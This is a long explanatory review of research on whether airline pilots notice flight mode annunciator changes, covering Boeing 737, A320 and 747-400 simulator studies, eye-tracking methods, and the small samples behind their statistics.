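# Evidence that pilots fail to notice flight mode annunciator changes

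## What the flight mode annunciator shows and how studies test whether pilots noticed

The flight mode annunciator (FMA) is a row of short text labels on an airliner's instrument panel that shows which modes the autopilot and autothrottle are in. A mode is a setting that determines the automation's target and how it meets that target, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed descent. Modes change many times between take-off and landing. Some changes result directly from a pilot's input, and the automation makes others by itself when the flight reaches a set condition.

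Since the 1990s, researchers have used simulators to test whether airline pilots notice these changes. Pilots often do not look at the FMA. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a study of twelve simulated Boeing 737 flights in which pilots never looked at the FMA after about 40% of mode changes. Looking is often not enough. In a Boeing 747-400 simulator, several pilots looked at a mode that would keep the aircraft from descending on schedule and left it engaged.

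These pilots lacked mode awareness, which means knowing which modes are active and what they will make the aircraft do next. A crew without it is vulnerable to an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

### The labels and the panel that selects them

Each pilot has a primary flight display (PFD), which shows attitude (pitch and bank), airspeed, altitude and heading on one screen. These indications are raw data, meaning they show what the aircraft itself is doing. The FMA is at the top of the same screen and shows the state of the automation.

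According to *B737-800 NG Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, from the enthusiast guide Flaps 2 Approach, the FMA on the Boeing 737-800 has three columns and two rows. The left column shows the autothrottle mode, the centre column shows the roll or lateral mode, which governs turns, and the right column shows the pitch or vertical mode, which governs climb and descent. Green labels show active modes, which are in control now. White labels show armed modes, which will take over once a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the radio beam that leads to the runway. A larger label underneath shows the autopilot's status.

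Airbus's display has five columns and shows armed modes in cyan, according to *Flight Mode Annunciator*, FlyByWire's documentation for an A320 simulator. The two extra columns show the aircraft's approach capability and whether the autopilot, flight director and autothrust are on. (The flight director draws steering cues on the PFD that a pilot can follow when flying by hand.) Both manufacturers put a box around a new label for ten seconds.

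Pilots select modes on a separate panel, the mode control panel (MCP), a strip of knobs and buttons below the windscreen that Airbus calls the flight control unit. They use the same panel to engage the autopilot and autothrottle and to set target speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed. They can also type a whole route into the flight management computer, which then selects modes and targets as the flight proceeds.

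Pilots have good reason to confirm a mode somewhere other than on the button that selects it, because pressing the button only requests the mode, and the result can differ. Flaps 2 Approach's *737 Automatic Flight Systems Summary* gives two cases: pressing a button has no effect if the mode would conflict with what the system is doing, and the ALT HOLD button can be dark while the aircraft is holding the altitude set on the panel. Many mode changes involve no button at all. Pilots therefore need a display of the automation's actual state. Each pilot has one, the flight mode annunciator, at the top of the PFD, next to the speed and altitude that the modes control.

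A pilot who has just made a selection is looking at the panel, but the result appears on the PFD. Pilots and flight deck designers in Sarter's focus groups said that pilots watch the panel while they enter a target and do not go on to check the PFD. FAA guidance tells crews always to check the FMA after a selection, and SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* notes that airline training stresses the same habit.

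### A climb and level-off, label by label

Suppose a Boeing 737 is flying level at 5,000 feet on autopilot and autothrottle when a controller clears it to 10,000 feet. The pilot sets the new altitude on the mode control panel and presses LVL CHG (level change). The annunciator labels for the climb come from the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021), and the autothrottle labels at level-off come from AviationHunt's *B737 Mode Control Panel*.

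| Moment | Active autothrottle mode | Active roll mode | Active pitch mode | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at 5,000 feet | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD | – |
| Pilot sets 10,000 feet | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD | No change yet |
| Pilot presses LVL CHG | N1 | HDG SEL | MCP SPD | Pilot |
| Approaching 10,000 feet | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT ACQ | Automation |
| Level at 10,000 feet | MCP SPD | HDG SEL | ALT HOLD | Automation |

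HDG SEL (heading select) is displayed throughout and means that the aircraft is following a heading from the panel. In level flight, the autothrottle holds the speed by adjusting thrust while the autopilot holds the altitude. In the climb, the autothrottle sets climb thrust, shown as N1 (the rotation speed of the engine's fan), and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The label MCP SPD therefore moves from the left column to the right, and a pilot who reads the label without its column does not know which system is controlling the speed. Near 10,000 feet, the pitch mode changes to ALT ACQ (altitude acquire) and then to ALT HOLD. During ALT ACQ, the autopilot flattens the climb and the autothrottle resumes controlling the speed.

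One button press changed two labels, and the automation then changed three more without further input. These automatic changes can have precise triggers. Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026) describes an autopilot that switches from altitude capture to altitude hold within 50 feet of the selected altitude.

The pilot doesn't need to intervene during this climb, but the automatic mode changes matter because they alter what the pilot's next input will do. If the pilot dials in a new altitude during ALT ACQ, the 737 switches to V/S (vertical speed) mode and keeps climbing or descending at its existing rate. *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event* describes a worse case in an MD-80, an older airliner. The pilot wanted a gentler level-off, checked the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the FMA, and reached for the vertical speed wheel. After the FMA check but before the pilot touched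 the wheel, the pitch mode automatically changed from IAS (a climb at constant airspeed) to ALT CAP (altitude capture). Touching the wheel then cleared the altitude target, and the aircraft climbed through it.

Vertical navigation (VNAV), the function that follows a programmed vertical path, adds submodes with similar names. When VNAV levels a 737 off at the altitude set on the MCP, the pitch label is VNAV ALT. The label is VNAV PTH if the aircraft levels off at an altitude in the programmed route, according to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*. The aircraft flies level in both submodes, so pilots can't tell from the raw data which one is active.

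### Four links from display to response

To respond correctly to a mode, a pilot has to look at the FMA, recognise the label, understand its consequence and act. Mumaw and Billman describe nearly the same sequence in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, but they treat projection, working out what the aircraft will do next, as a separate stage.

Their main example is a Boeing 747-400 cruising in VNAV ALT, a mode in which the aircraft will not begin its descent at the planned point. To prevent this, the pilot must look at the label, notice that it ends in ALT rather than PTH, know that ALT means no descent, and change the mode in time. If any of these four steps fails, the aircraft stays at cruise altitude, so the failures look the same from the outside. They need different remedies, though, because a more conspicuous label doesn't help a pilot who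 never learned what VNAV ALT does. In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-3*, an FAA advisory committee on airline training emphasized the third step, knowing what the mode does. It argued that understanding a mode's consequences and anticipating the next mode are central, and that callouts, the standard spoken announcements of the mode, are not the main concern.

Eye trackers show whether a pilot looked at the flight mode annunciator (FMA). To test whether the pilot recognized the mode, researchers use recall probes, in which they briefly hide the displays and ask which mode was showing. Some researchers wait until after the flight to ask, which avoids interrupting the pilot but also tests memory. Pilots who expect questions about the FMA may also look at it more than they otherwise would. Conversation between the pilots is a more natural source of evidence, but a pilot who says nothing may still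 have noticed the change.

Interviews and knowledge questions test understanding. A researcher might ask how each VNAV submode behaves, or whether the pilot knows that the autothrottle no longer controls airspeed when its label reads HOLD. A right answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because a pilot who answers correctly in a quiet room may not recall the knowledge during a busy descent.

Control actions test the whole chain at once, and Mumaw and Billman suggest that they may be the "gold standard". But they can show whether a pilot noticed the mode only when it calls for an action. In the ordinary climb above, a pilot would do nothing whether or not they noticed the changes, so experimenters have to build scenarios in which the active mode is wrong for the situation. Even then, a pilot may fix the problem without having read the FMA, for example after seeing that the altimeter still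 shows cruise altitude. This is one reason to measure the earlier links as well, as Mumaw and Billman advise.

### Measuring where pilots look

An eye tracker estimates where the eyes are pointing many times a second. A fixation is a brief rest of the eyes on one spot. Researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest and count the fixations in each. An unbroken run of fixations inside one area is called a dwell. If researchers treat the whole PFD as one area, they cannot tell a look at the FMA from a look at the airspeed.

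Percentage dwell time is the most common summary of eye-tracking data. Sarter defines it as the dwell time on one area divided by the dwell time on all areas. It gives a fair picture of a pilot's priorities over a flight but does not show when the pilot looked at each area. If a pilot looks at the FMA for 72 seconds of a 40-minute flight, the figure is 3%, whether the pilot glanced at it after each mode change or looked at it for long stretches during an uneventful cruise. A low percentage also does not prove that the pilot neglected the FMA, because a short label takes very little time to read.

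To find out whether pilots noticed a particular mode change, researchers need to link fixations to that change. Visual verification is a fixation on the FMA within a time window that researchers set after a mode change. A twenty-second window will count some looks that a ten-second window leaves out. A pilot who scans the FMA every few seconds will also meet the criterion without reacting to the change, though the new label will have been in view.

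Airliners have two pilots. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring (called "pilot not flying" in older papers) watches it and handles supporting tasks. Most of the experiments in Sarter's review tracked only one pilot's eyes, so the other pilot may have seen a change that the tracked pilot missed.

### Where gaze and awareness part

A fixation is weak evidence that a pilot took anything in. Pilots' minds wander during routine monitoring while their eyes stay on the instruments, and a pilot can look at a display while listening to a complicated instruction on the radio. Even a pilot who is paying full attention to the right spot can miss a change. Mumaw and Billman point to inattentional blindness, the failure to see something unexpected in plain view. In a 1999 experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the people following the action in a video missed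 a person in a gorilla suit walking through it.

Expectation probably makes this worse for the FMA. Mumaw and Billman found from interviews that pilots generally look at an indication with a strong idea of what it will show. This habit is efficient and can help a pilot spot a value that does not fit. But it also means that a pilot may only glance at the FMA to check for the expected label, and VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH are easy to confuse at a glance.

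Some researchers hope to use microsaccades to tell whether a person who looked at something also noticed it. Microsaccades are tiny involuntary eye movements that occur during a fixation and become more frequent when a task demands a lot of visual attention. Sarter thinks the approach needs further validation, and it requires equipment that samples eye movements around 1,200 times a second.

Gaze data can also underestimate what pilots notice, because pilots pick up some information from peripheral vision without fixating on it. Mumaw and Billman's examples all involve movement, such as the rolling airspeed and altitude scales or the other pilot's larger movements. A pilot might well notice a new box at the edge of vision, but reading small text there is much harder, so pilots are unlikely to pick up many mode changes this way. It is more plausible that they infer the mode without looking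 at the display. A pilot who has just pressed LVL CHG knows what should appear, and one who watches the altimeter settle at 10,000 feet can guess that the aircraft is holding altitude. Such guesses are usually right, but they fail in the cases that matter most, when the automation is in a mode the pilot did not choose and the raw data still look normal.

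## The first simulator studies, 1992 to 2001

By 1991, highly automated airliners with two-pilot crews had been in service for ten years, and US accident rates had held steady or fallen. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, saw a contrary trend in a small group of accidents involving the way crews and automation worked together. In some, the automation worked as designed, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

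Sarter and Woods (1993) examined whether ordinary crews had the same difficulties on ordinary flights, which accident reports could not show. Their report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected three studies of pilots on the Boeing 737-300. They surveyed airline pilots, watched others learn to fly the aircraft, and then built a simulator experiment around the problems they had found.

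### What pilots reported

The survey, first published in 1992, followed up Earl Wiener's earlier work on the Boeing 757. About 55% of Wiener's pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline, with broadly similar results. They also asked the pilots to describe each surprise in detail. They sent 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies, from pilots who averaged 944 hours on the 737-300.

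Problems with entering data accounted for 54 reports, largely because the airline was running three versions of the software with different entry formats. Another 38 concerned how VNAV calculates and flies its path, including nine in which it did not start descending at the planned point. A further 28 described mode changes the pilot had not commanded. The most common was a switch from V/S, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent, to LVL CHG, which gives priority to airspeed. The automation makes this switch when the chosen rate pushes the airspeed out of its target range, and the aircraft's vertical speed can then change sharply.

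One crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller held them at 29,000 and they did not update the entry. When they reached the displayed descent point, the aircraft stayed level even though the autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV were all engaged. The airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots looked for the cause. Once they started down, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute to regain the programmed path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

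Only 15% of the pilots replied, and the questionnaire asked specifically for surprises, so the counts show which kinds were reported most often but not how often pilots met them. *Automation surprise*, a later survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, gives a better estimate of frequency, at about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state.

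Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews during fifteen training sessions on a 737-300 simulator. Most crews mastered the basic operations within the first three stages of the course but still had trouble with automatic mode changes in the later sessions. For example, some did not keep track of the change to ALT HOLD at the end of a climb, after which the aircraft stays at that altitude until the pilot engages a climb mode again. Some pilots could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal take-off but could not work out what it would do if they abandoned one. Psychologists use the term inert knowledge for facts that a person can state but does not use when the situation requires them.

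### The 737-300 experiment

Twenty airline pilots took part in the experiment, which was published in a journal in 1994. Fourteen had an average of 1,011 hours on highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator without motion. An instructor played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them and recorded what the pilot did.

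The pilots had to fly some of the test events. Other events were hypothetical, and the researchers asked about them during quiet parts of the flight or just before or after it.

| Event | Flown or asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up an automatic approach | Flown | 8 of 20 engaged the mode without first lowering the altitude on the panel |
| Entering a new target | Flown | 7 of 20 failed at least once to engage a mode that would pursue it |
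| Losing the glideslope signal | Flown | Some took several minutes to notice |
| Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | Asked | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predicting the FMA labels during take-off | Asked | 15 of 20 could not name both main autothrottle labels |
| Saying when the go-around mode becomes available | Asked | 15 of 20 did not know the altitude |
| Leaving approach mode on final descent | Asked | 7 of 20 knew no method, and 7 more mixed methods that work with ones that don't |
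| Climbing too steeply in V/S | Asked | 11 of 20 did not know what the automation would do |

The clearest surprise that pilots encountered while flying came during the automatic approach. In an instrument landing system, one radio beam, the localizer, marks the line of the runway, and another, the glideslope, marks the descent path. The 737's approach mode, APPR, follows both. When the instructor cleared the pilot for the approach, the pilot had to set a lower altitude on the mode control panel and then engage APPR. Eight pilots engaged APPR without first setting the lower altitude. They expected the aircraft to descend and were surprised when it stayed level. The automation was still holding the altitude set on the panel.

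Sarter and Woods do not record what the FMA showed at that moment. When a 737 is holding the altitude set on the panel, the active pitch label is normally ALT HOLD. A pilot who read it could have seen that the aircraft was holding altitude, but not that the altitude setting was the reason or that they needed to lower it. The eight pilots did notice that the aircraft was not descending. Their mistake came earlier, when they forgot or did not know that APPR needed a lower altitude.

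The researchers did set out the labels for the take-off question. The pilot moves the throttles forward and presses a button, and the autothrottle's label changes from ARM to N1 as it advances the throttles to take-off thrust. At 64 knots the label changes to THR HOLD, and from then on the throttles stay wherever the pilot moves them by hand. Below 64 knots, a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again.

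The sixteen pilots who omitted this step said they would close the throttles, select reverse thrust and brake. Three realized their mistake when the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly. Two others were unsure, so they said they would hold the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that they would do so in a real take-off, since a pilot who does not expect the throttles to move has no reason to guard them. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen if it stayed connected.

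The glideslope failure was the part of the experiment that came closest to testing whether pilots notice a change. At about 3,000 feet the researchers cut the signal, and the glideslope indication and the flight director's steering bars disappeared from the attitude display. The aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realize something was wrong, although the observer judged that they were looking straight at the display. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so a delay of that length would use up much of the remaining descent. But the researchers did not time these delays. When they asked about the effects of the failure, 54% of pilots answered correctly. That percentage cannot come from a group of twenty, and the paper gives no other group size.

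Experience helped with some tasks more than others. Five of the six trainees failed at least once to engage a mode after entering a target, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. If experience made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Most of these omissions involved VNAV or LNAV, the lateral mode that follows the programmed route. Pilots type the targets for both modes on a keypad but engage them with buttons on the mode control panel, and Sarter and Woods thought the distance between the keypad and the panel might explain why pilots forgot.

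Experienced pilots also chose modes partly to make it easier to track which ones were active. When they had to descend unexpectedly from 29,000 feet to avoid traffic, eleven of the fourteen experienced pilots reprogrammed VNAV, while five of the six trainees used LVL CHG. The experienced pilots said that they had enough time to reprogram at that altitude, and that switching out of VNAV and back would make the active modes and targets harder to follow.

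These pilots still had gaps in their knowledge, and some were unaware of them until the experiment. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said in a debriefing. Pilots have few chances to discover such gaps in normal flying, because they can stay with a handful of familiar modes and rarely face events such as an abandoned take-off.

### Errors of noticing and gaps in knowledge

Sarter and Woods blamed many of these failures on a lack of mode awareness. They traced it to displays that gave weak feedback on what the automation was doing and to pilots' incomplete or mistaken understanding of how the modes worked. They argued that each problem made the other worse. Pilots who get little feedback have few chances to correct a mistaken belief, which in turn keeps them from knowing which labels to watch.

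The experiment provides much better evidence of gaps in knowledge than of failures to notice. Five of the eight results in the table come from questions about how the system behaves. A pilot who cannot say when the go-around mode becomes available may still read every label on the display. The approach set-up also mainly tests whether pilots know or remember a required step.

The other two results have more to do with attention, but neither tests whether a pilot saw a new mode label. Pilots who entered a target without engaging a mode had no new label to notice, though a look at the FMA would have shown them that the old mode was still active. In the glideslope failure, the most obvious signs were elsewhere on the attitude display. The experiment had no eye tracker, so the observer could only estimate where pilots were looking. The early evidence that pilots missed mode changes in flight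 therefore comes mostly from their own accounts in the survey.

Asking pilots questions during a flight also affects the result. Sarter and Woods criticized recall probes because pilots can learn from a question what is relevant. Their own question about the autothrottle prompted three pilots to correct their answers. Prompts like this make pilots look more aware than they would be without them. But a pilot answering a hypothetical question doesn't see the throttles move or feel the aircraft accelerate, and might respond better to the real event.

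The percentages are rough because only twenty pilots took part. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 64% for the share who set up the approach incorrectly (eight pilots) and about 56% to 94% for the share who left out the autothrottle (sixteen pilots). These intervals assume a random sample, but the participants were volunteers from one airline. The experiment can support the claim that gaps in knowledge were common among pilots like these, including experienced ones, but it cannot give a reliable error rate for airline pilots in general.

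### The Airbus A320

The Airbus A320 was a newer design than the 737-300, an early automated airliner, and its automation was more autonomous. By 1990 one had crashed after a mode change, on approach to Bangalore in India. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The automation was already levelling off, and the new selection put it into OPEN DESCENT mode. In this mode the engines go to idle, the autopilot controls speed by pitching the nose up or down, and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

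Sarter and Woods suggested that the pilot did not expect the selection to change the mode and so did not watch the FMA closely. This is an inference about the pilot's thinking, but it fits the way the modes work because, as on the 737, selecting a new altitude has a different effect during a level-off than at other times. Sarter and Woods also warned that as automation does more by itself, pilots can get into trouble by failing to step in as well as by pressing the wrong button.

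To find out whether the newer design had changed the problem, the two researchers collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots and asked them how they monitored the automation. They then ran a full-mission A320 simulation and published the results in 2000. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, so the problem was not limited to the 737-300 or to Boeing's way of arranging modes. The studies don't show which aircraft was worse, because the simulators and scenarios differed.

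### What eye trackers could add

By 2001, researchers such as Diez and colleagues were also tracking pilots' eyes while the pilots used flight management systems. Gaze records could supply what the 737-300 experiment lacked, but records from a small group can support only limited conclusions. In a group of three, a pilot who looked at the FMA twice as much as each of the other two would raise the average by a third.

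Recall questions can be informative even with a small group. Suppose five pilots recall altitude and airspeed well but throttle and pitch modes poorly. General inattention or poor memory would not easily explain that difference. But five pilots are too few to estimate how large the difference is among pilots in general. Even if all five failed to recall a mode, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend down to about 48%.

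Such a result would also not establish the cause. Pilots use altitude and airspeed constantly and repeat assigned altitudes to controllers, which helps them remember the numbers. A pilot who read a mode label, found what they expected and forgot the exact wording a minute later would give the same wrong answer as a pilot who never looked at it. Only a record of where each pilot looked after the mode changed could distinguish the two cases.

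## The Boeing 747-400 study: pilots who looked at the mode and did not act

By February 2000, a team from NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois had recorded the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots, and what they did with the automation, on a simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. After the flight, the team tested how well each pilot understood the automation. The team wrote up the results that year, and Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published them in the journal *Human Factors* in 2007. Because all three kinds of evidence came from the same pilots, the researchers could often distinguish pilots who never looked at a mode label from those who looked at it and did nothing.

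In *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) began by asking whether pilots lose track of the automation because they scan their displays poorly or because they understand the system too little to know what to expect from it.

### The flight and its staged events

The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the 747-400. The simulator did not move, but the researchers otherwise kept the flight close to ordinary airline work. The pilots used real airline checklists and procedures, and a controller spoke to them from another location.

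Each participant was the pilot flying, and an experimenter acted as the pilot monitoring. This kept the second pilot's behaviour similar across flights, but it also removed a safeguard, because on an airline flight a colleague might spot a wrong mode and mention it. The study therefore measured what one pilot catches alone, not the error rate for crews.

The one-hour flight included a series of events that tested how pilots managed and monitored the automation.

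| Event | Effect on the automation | What the pilot had to do |
|---|---|---|
| New take-off runway | Take-off speeds disappeared, a gap opened in the programmed route, and one altitude limit changed from "at 9,000 feet" to "at or above 9,000 feet" | Restore the entries |
| New altitude limit during departure | The aircraft left VNAV | Re-engage VNAV |
| False pitch label during the climb | None | Notice it |
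| Controller steers the aircraft off its route | The aircraft left LNAV and VNAV | Re-engage both |
| New cruise altitude | The pitch mode changed to VNAV ALT | Return to VNAV PTH before the descent point |
| Speed and altitude limits on the arrival | None | Stay in VNAV PTH |
| Instruction to slow down | None | Manage speed through cruise and descent |
| False pitch label during the descent | None | Notice it |
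| False autothrottle label later in the descent | None | Notice it |
| Loss of the glideslope signal on approach | The glideslope indication disappeared | Notice that it had gone |

Most of these events are routine, since controllers often change a runway or a cruising altitude. The difficulty came from the side effects, because a pilot who entered the new runway correctly still had to find out what the computer had deleted. The study also repeated the glideslope failure from the earlier 737-300 experiment, this time tracking the pilots' eye movements.

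According to Mumaw and Billman, the researchers asked the pilots after the flight how each VNAV submode behaves. This timing kept the questions from prompting the pilots during the flight, as a question had in the 737-300 experiment. But a pilot who had just been surprised by VNAV could have worked out the reason before being asked, so a right answer does not prove that the pilot knew it in cruise.

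### Short and infrequent glances

The researchers treated the pitch, roll and autothrottle labels as three separate areas of interest, which let them tell which label a pilot had looked at. These areas are so small that an error of a degree or so could assign a glance to the wrong label. In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) ask whether eye-tracking data are as precise as researchers assume, and whether researchers should be more cautious about assigning fixations to small areas.

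Averaged over the phases of flight, pilots looked at the PFD 31% of the time and at the navigation display, which shows a map of the route, 25% of the time. They looked at the FMA about 2.5% of the time. A glance at the FMA lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the PFD.

The balance shifted during the flight. Mumaw and colleagues give these averages for seventeen of the twenty pilots:

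| Phase | PFD | Navigation display | Outside view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off roll | 14% | 2% | 70% |
| Climb | 38% | 26% | 4% |
| Cruise | 22% | 22% | 1% |
| Descent in VNAV | 32% | 33% | 1% |
| Approach and landing | 40% | 23% | 12% |

After takeoff, pilots looked at the PFD least during cruise. This is reasonable, because altitude and speed barely change then. But the PFD also contains the FMA, so pilots were looking less at that display during the phase in which the new cruise altitude changed the pitch mode.

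On approach with the autopilot engaged, pilots spent 14% of their time looking at the attitude indicator, 9% at airspeed, 7% at altitude and 2% at the FMA. Some of this gap is expected, because airspeed and altitude change continuously while a mode label can stay the same for many minutes. The low share matters more if pilots also failed to look when the label changed.

Sarter offers two possible explanations for the short glances. Pilots may need little time to read such a short label, or they may judge what the automation is doing mainly from the aircraft's speed and altitude and give the label only a cursory check.

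The small 2001 eye-tracking study by Diez and colleagues lends some support to the idea of a cursory check. Five Boeing 777 pilots flew a desktop simulator of the 747-400, and the researchers interrupted them to ask what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They could say whether some mode was engaged but often not which one, and they had particular trouble with the VNAV submodes. They also tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they recalled correctly. That was only a trend among five pilots, but in the larger study, glances at the FMA and glances at the rest of the PFD differed by about the same amount.

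### Checking after a mode change

To find out whether pilots checked a new mode, the researchers looked for a fixation on the FMA within 10 seconds and within 20 seconds of the change. The green box was still around the label during the first 10 seconds. They divided the changes into three groups: changes pilots made themselves, automatic changes pilots could expect from what the aircraft was doing, such as reaching an assigned altitude, and automatic changes that were harder to foresee.

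| Kind of change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

Pilots did not check about a third of their own selections, so making the change themselves did not make them more likely to look. Mumaw had listed the distance between the mode control panel and the FMA as a concern before the results were available. Pilots may also have felt sure enough of the mode they had just selected to skip the check.

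Pilots missed more of the automatic changes that they had less reason to expect, as we would predict if expectation guides where pilots look. This is a problem because pilots most need the display for these changes. But the difference between 31% and 40% is modest. The changes came from only twenty flights, and one inattentive pilot could have missed many of them, so chance may account for part of the gap.

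When pilots looked at the FMA within 20 seconds of a mode change, they may have done so by chance. They spent 2.5% of their time looking at the FMA, in glances averaging 0.40 seconds, which works out to about one glance every 16 seconds. If those glances had come at random, about 71% of all 20-second periods would have contained one. The pilots looked within 20 seconds after 60% to 69% of actual mode changes.

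This comparison is rough because real glances come in clusters and some pilots look much more than others. In some of the eye-tracking studies that Mumaw and colleagues reviewed, individual pilots differed by a factor of two or more in how long they looked at an instrument. The clustering and the differences between pilots would both push the chance figure below 71%, as would counting only looks at the label that changed. Even so, routine scanning could account for much of what looks like checking, and there is no sign in the figures that a new label in a green box reliably attracted attention.

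### Three false labels

Three times, the researchers replaced a label on the FMA with one that did not belong in that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. The aircraft flew exactly as before, so the pilot could notice the error only from the display, not from an unexpected climb or change of speed.

Mumaw and colleagues report that eleven pilots looked at the first false label, ten at the second and ten at the third. A pilot said the mode was wrong in only one of these 31 cases. Sarter reports ten to twelve pilots on each occasion and places the one detection early in the descent. The difference does not affect the result, but both accounts come from members of the original team, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

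For each false label, the eye tracker recorded no look from about half of the pilots, even though the label was on the display for several minutes. A pilot who glanced at the FMA every 16 seconds would have looked at it about eleven times in three minutes. Some of these pilots may have looked only at the neighbouring labels, and the eye tracker probably lost some data. Any others must have gone much longer than average without checking the FMA.

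The results are harder to interpret for the pilots who did look. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that they either didn't take in the label or understood the modes too poorly to know that it was wrong. A third possibility is that a pilot noticed the odd label and saw no reason to mention it. The aircraft was climbing or descending as planned, so ignoring the label did no harm. Simulators also have faults, and a pilot sitting beside an experimenter might attribute a strange label to one.

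This objection limits what the false labels can show. A real mode change usually affects the aircraft eventually, and the pilot can then catch it on the altimeter or airspeed indicator. One detection in 31 looks is therefore a poor estimate of how often pilots would notice a change that mattered. It may also understate how often they noticed the false labels, since the test counted only the pilots who spoke up.

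But the pilots did not know that the labels were false. On a real flight, a label that does not fit the situation may be the first warning of what the aircraft will do next, and a pilot who understood it would have good reason to query it or select the mode again. Some pilots may have noticed and said nothing, but the objection explains the whole result only if nearly every pilot who looked did so on three separate occasions. Most of them probably did not register the label or did not recognize that it was wrong.

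### The descent that did not start

The change of cruise altitude avoids this objection. The label was accurate, and a pilot who ignored it would soon find the aircraft in the wrong place. The event unfolded as follows:

1. The aircraft was cruising in VNAV PTH. The flight management computer had calculated the top of descent, the point where the aircraft should start down to follow the programmed path.
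2. The controller assigned a new cruise altitude. The pilot typed it into the control display unit, the keypad and screen used to program the flight management computer.
3. The pitch mode changed to VNAV ALT. The pilot had asked for a new altitude, and the change of submode was a side effect.
4. The aircraft flew level, as it would have done in VNAV PTH, so the raw data gave no warning.
5. The aircraft reached the top of descent. In VNAV PTH it would have started down by itself, but in VNAV ALT it stayed level, because that mode holds an altitude until the pilot takes a further step.

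To avoid this, the pilot had to return to VNAV PTH between the third and fifth steps. VNAV remained engaged throughout, so a pilot who checked only that it was on could easily have missed the problem.

Only four of the twenty pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH before the top of descent. Mumaw and Billman report that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. Nine of the 737-300 pilots in the earlier survey had described much the same surprise on airline flights, so the study's scenario was not contrived.

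A late descent can quickly cause trouble because the aircraft gets further above its planned path with every mile. Mumaw and colleagues asked ten highly experienced pilots how they handle such difficult situations and worked through an example in which an aircraft at 31,000 feet has passed its planned descent point and must cross a waypoint at or below 16,000 feet. The pilots use a rule of thumb that allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so they need to start the 15,000-foot descent at least 45 miles before the waypoint. At a ground speed of 480 knots, each minute of delay uses up eight miles, or about 2,700 feet of descent by the same rule. Pilots can recover some of that by flying faster or extending the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag.

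In that example the controller has kept the aircraft high, and the pilots know it. They set a point beyond which they can no longer meet the limit and plan what to tell the controller if they reach it. They also know that once they start down, the label should change from VNAV ALT to VNAV SPD while the aircraft is above the programmed path, and then to VNAV PTH as it gets close to the path. They therefore check the FMA for a particular label at a particular time. Most pilots in the simulator had no such plan, because they did not realize the aircraft would stay high.

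### How much more looking could have helped

Nine of the sixteen pilots who failed to correct the mode had looked at the VNAV ALT label during cruise. The other seven either did not look at it or had missing eye-tracking data at that point.

A remedy that only made pilots look at the label could therefore have helped at most seven of the sixteen, and probably fewer. Some of the seven may have looked while the eye tracker was not recording. Others would have looked and still done nothing, as the nine did.

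If the four pilots who corrected the mode had all looked at the label first, then thirteen pilots looked and just under a third of them acted. As a rough estimate, if the remaining seven had also looked and had responded at the same rate, about two more would have corrected the mode, making six out of twenty instead of four.

The sample was small, so other pilots might do better or worse. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 44% for the share of pilots who corrected the mode, and about 30% to 80% for the share of unsuccessful pilots who had looked at the label. Nine could be an undercount of those who looked, because some data were lost. A second airline pilot would also have improved the odds of catching the mode. If each pilot independently had a one-in-five chance, a crew of two would catch it 36% of the time, though two pilots with the same training would probably do worse because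 they would tend to share gaps in knowledge.

It is less clear why the nine who looked did nothing. Mumaw and Billman allow for two explanations. The pilots may not have registered which submode the label showed, or may have known it was VNAV ALT without understanding what that submode would do. The short glances and the poor recall of VNAV submodes in the study by Diez and colleagues fit the first explanation. A label that looked less like VNAV PTH might have helped a pilot who misread VNAV ALT.

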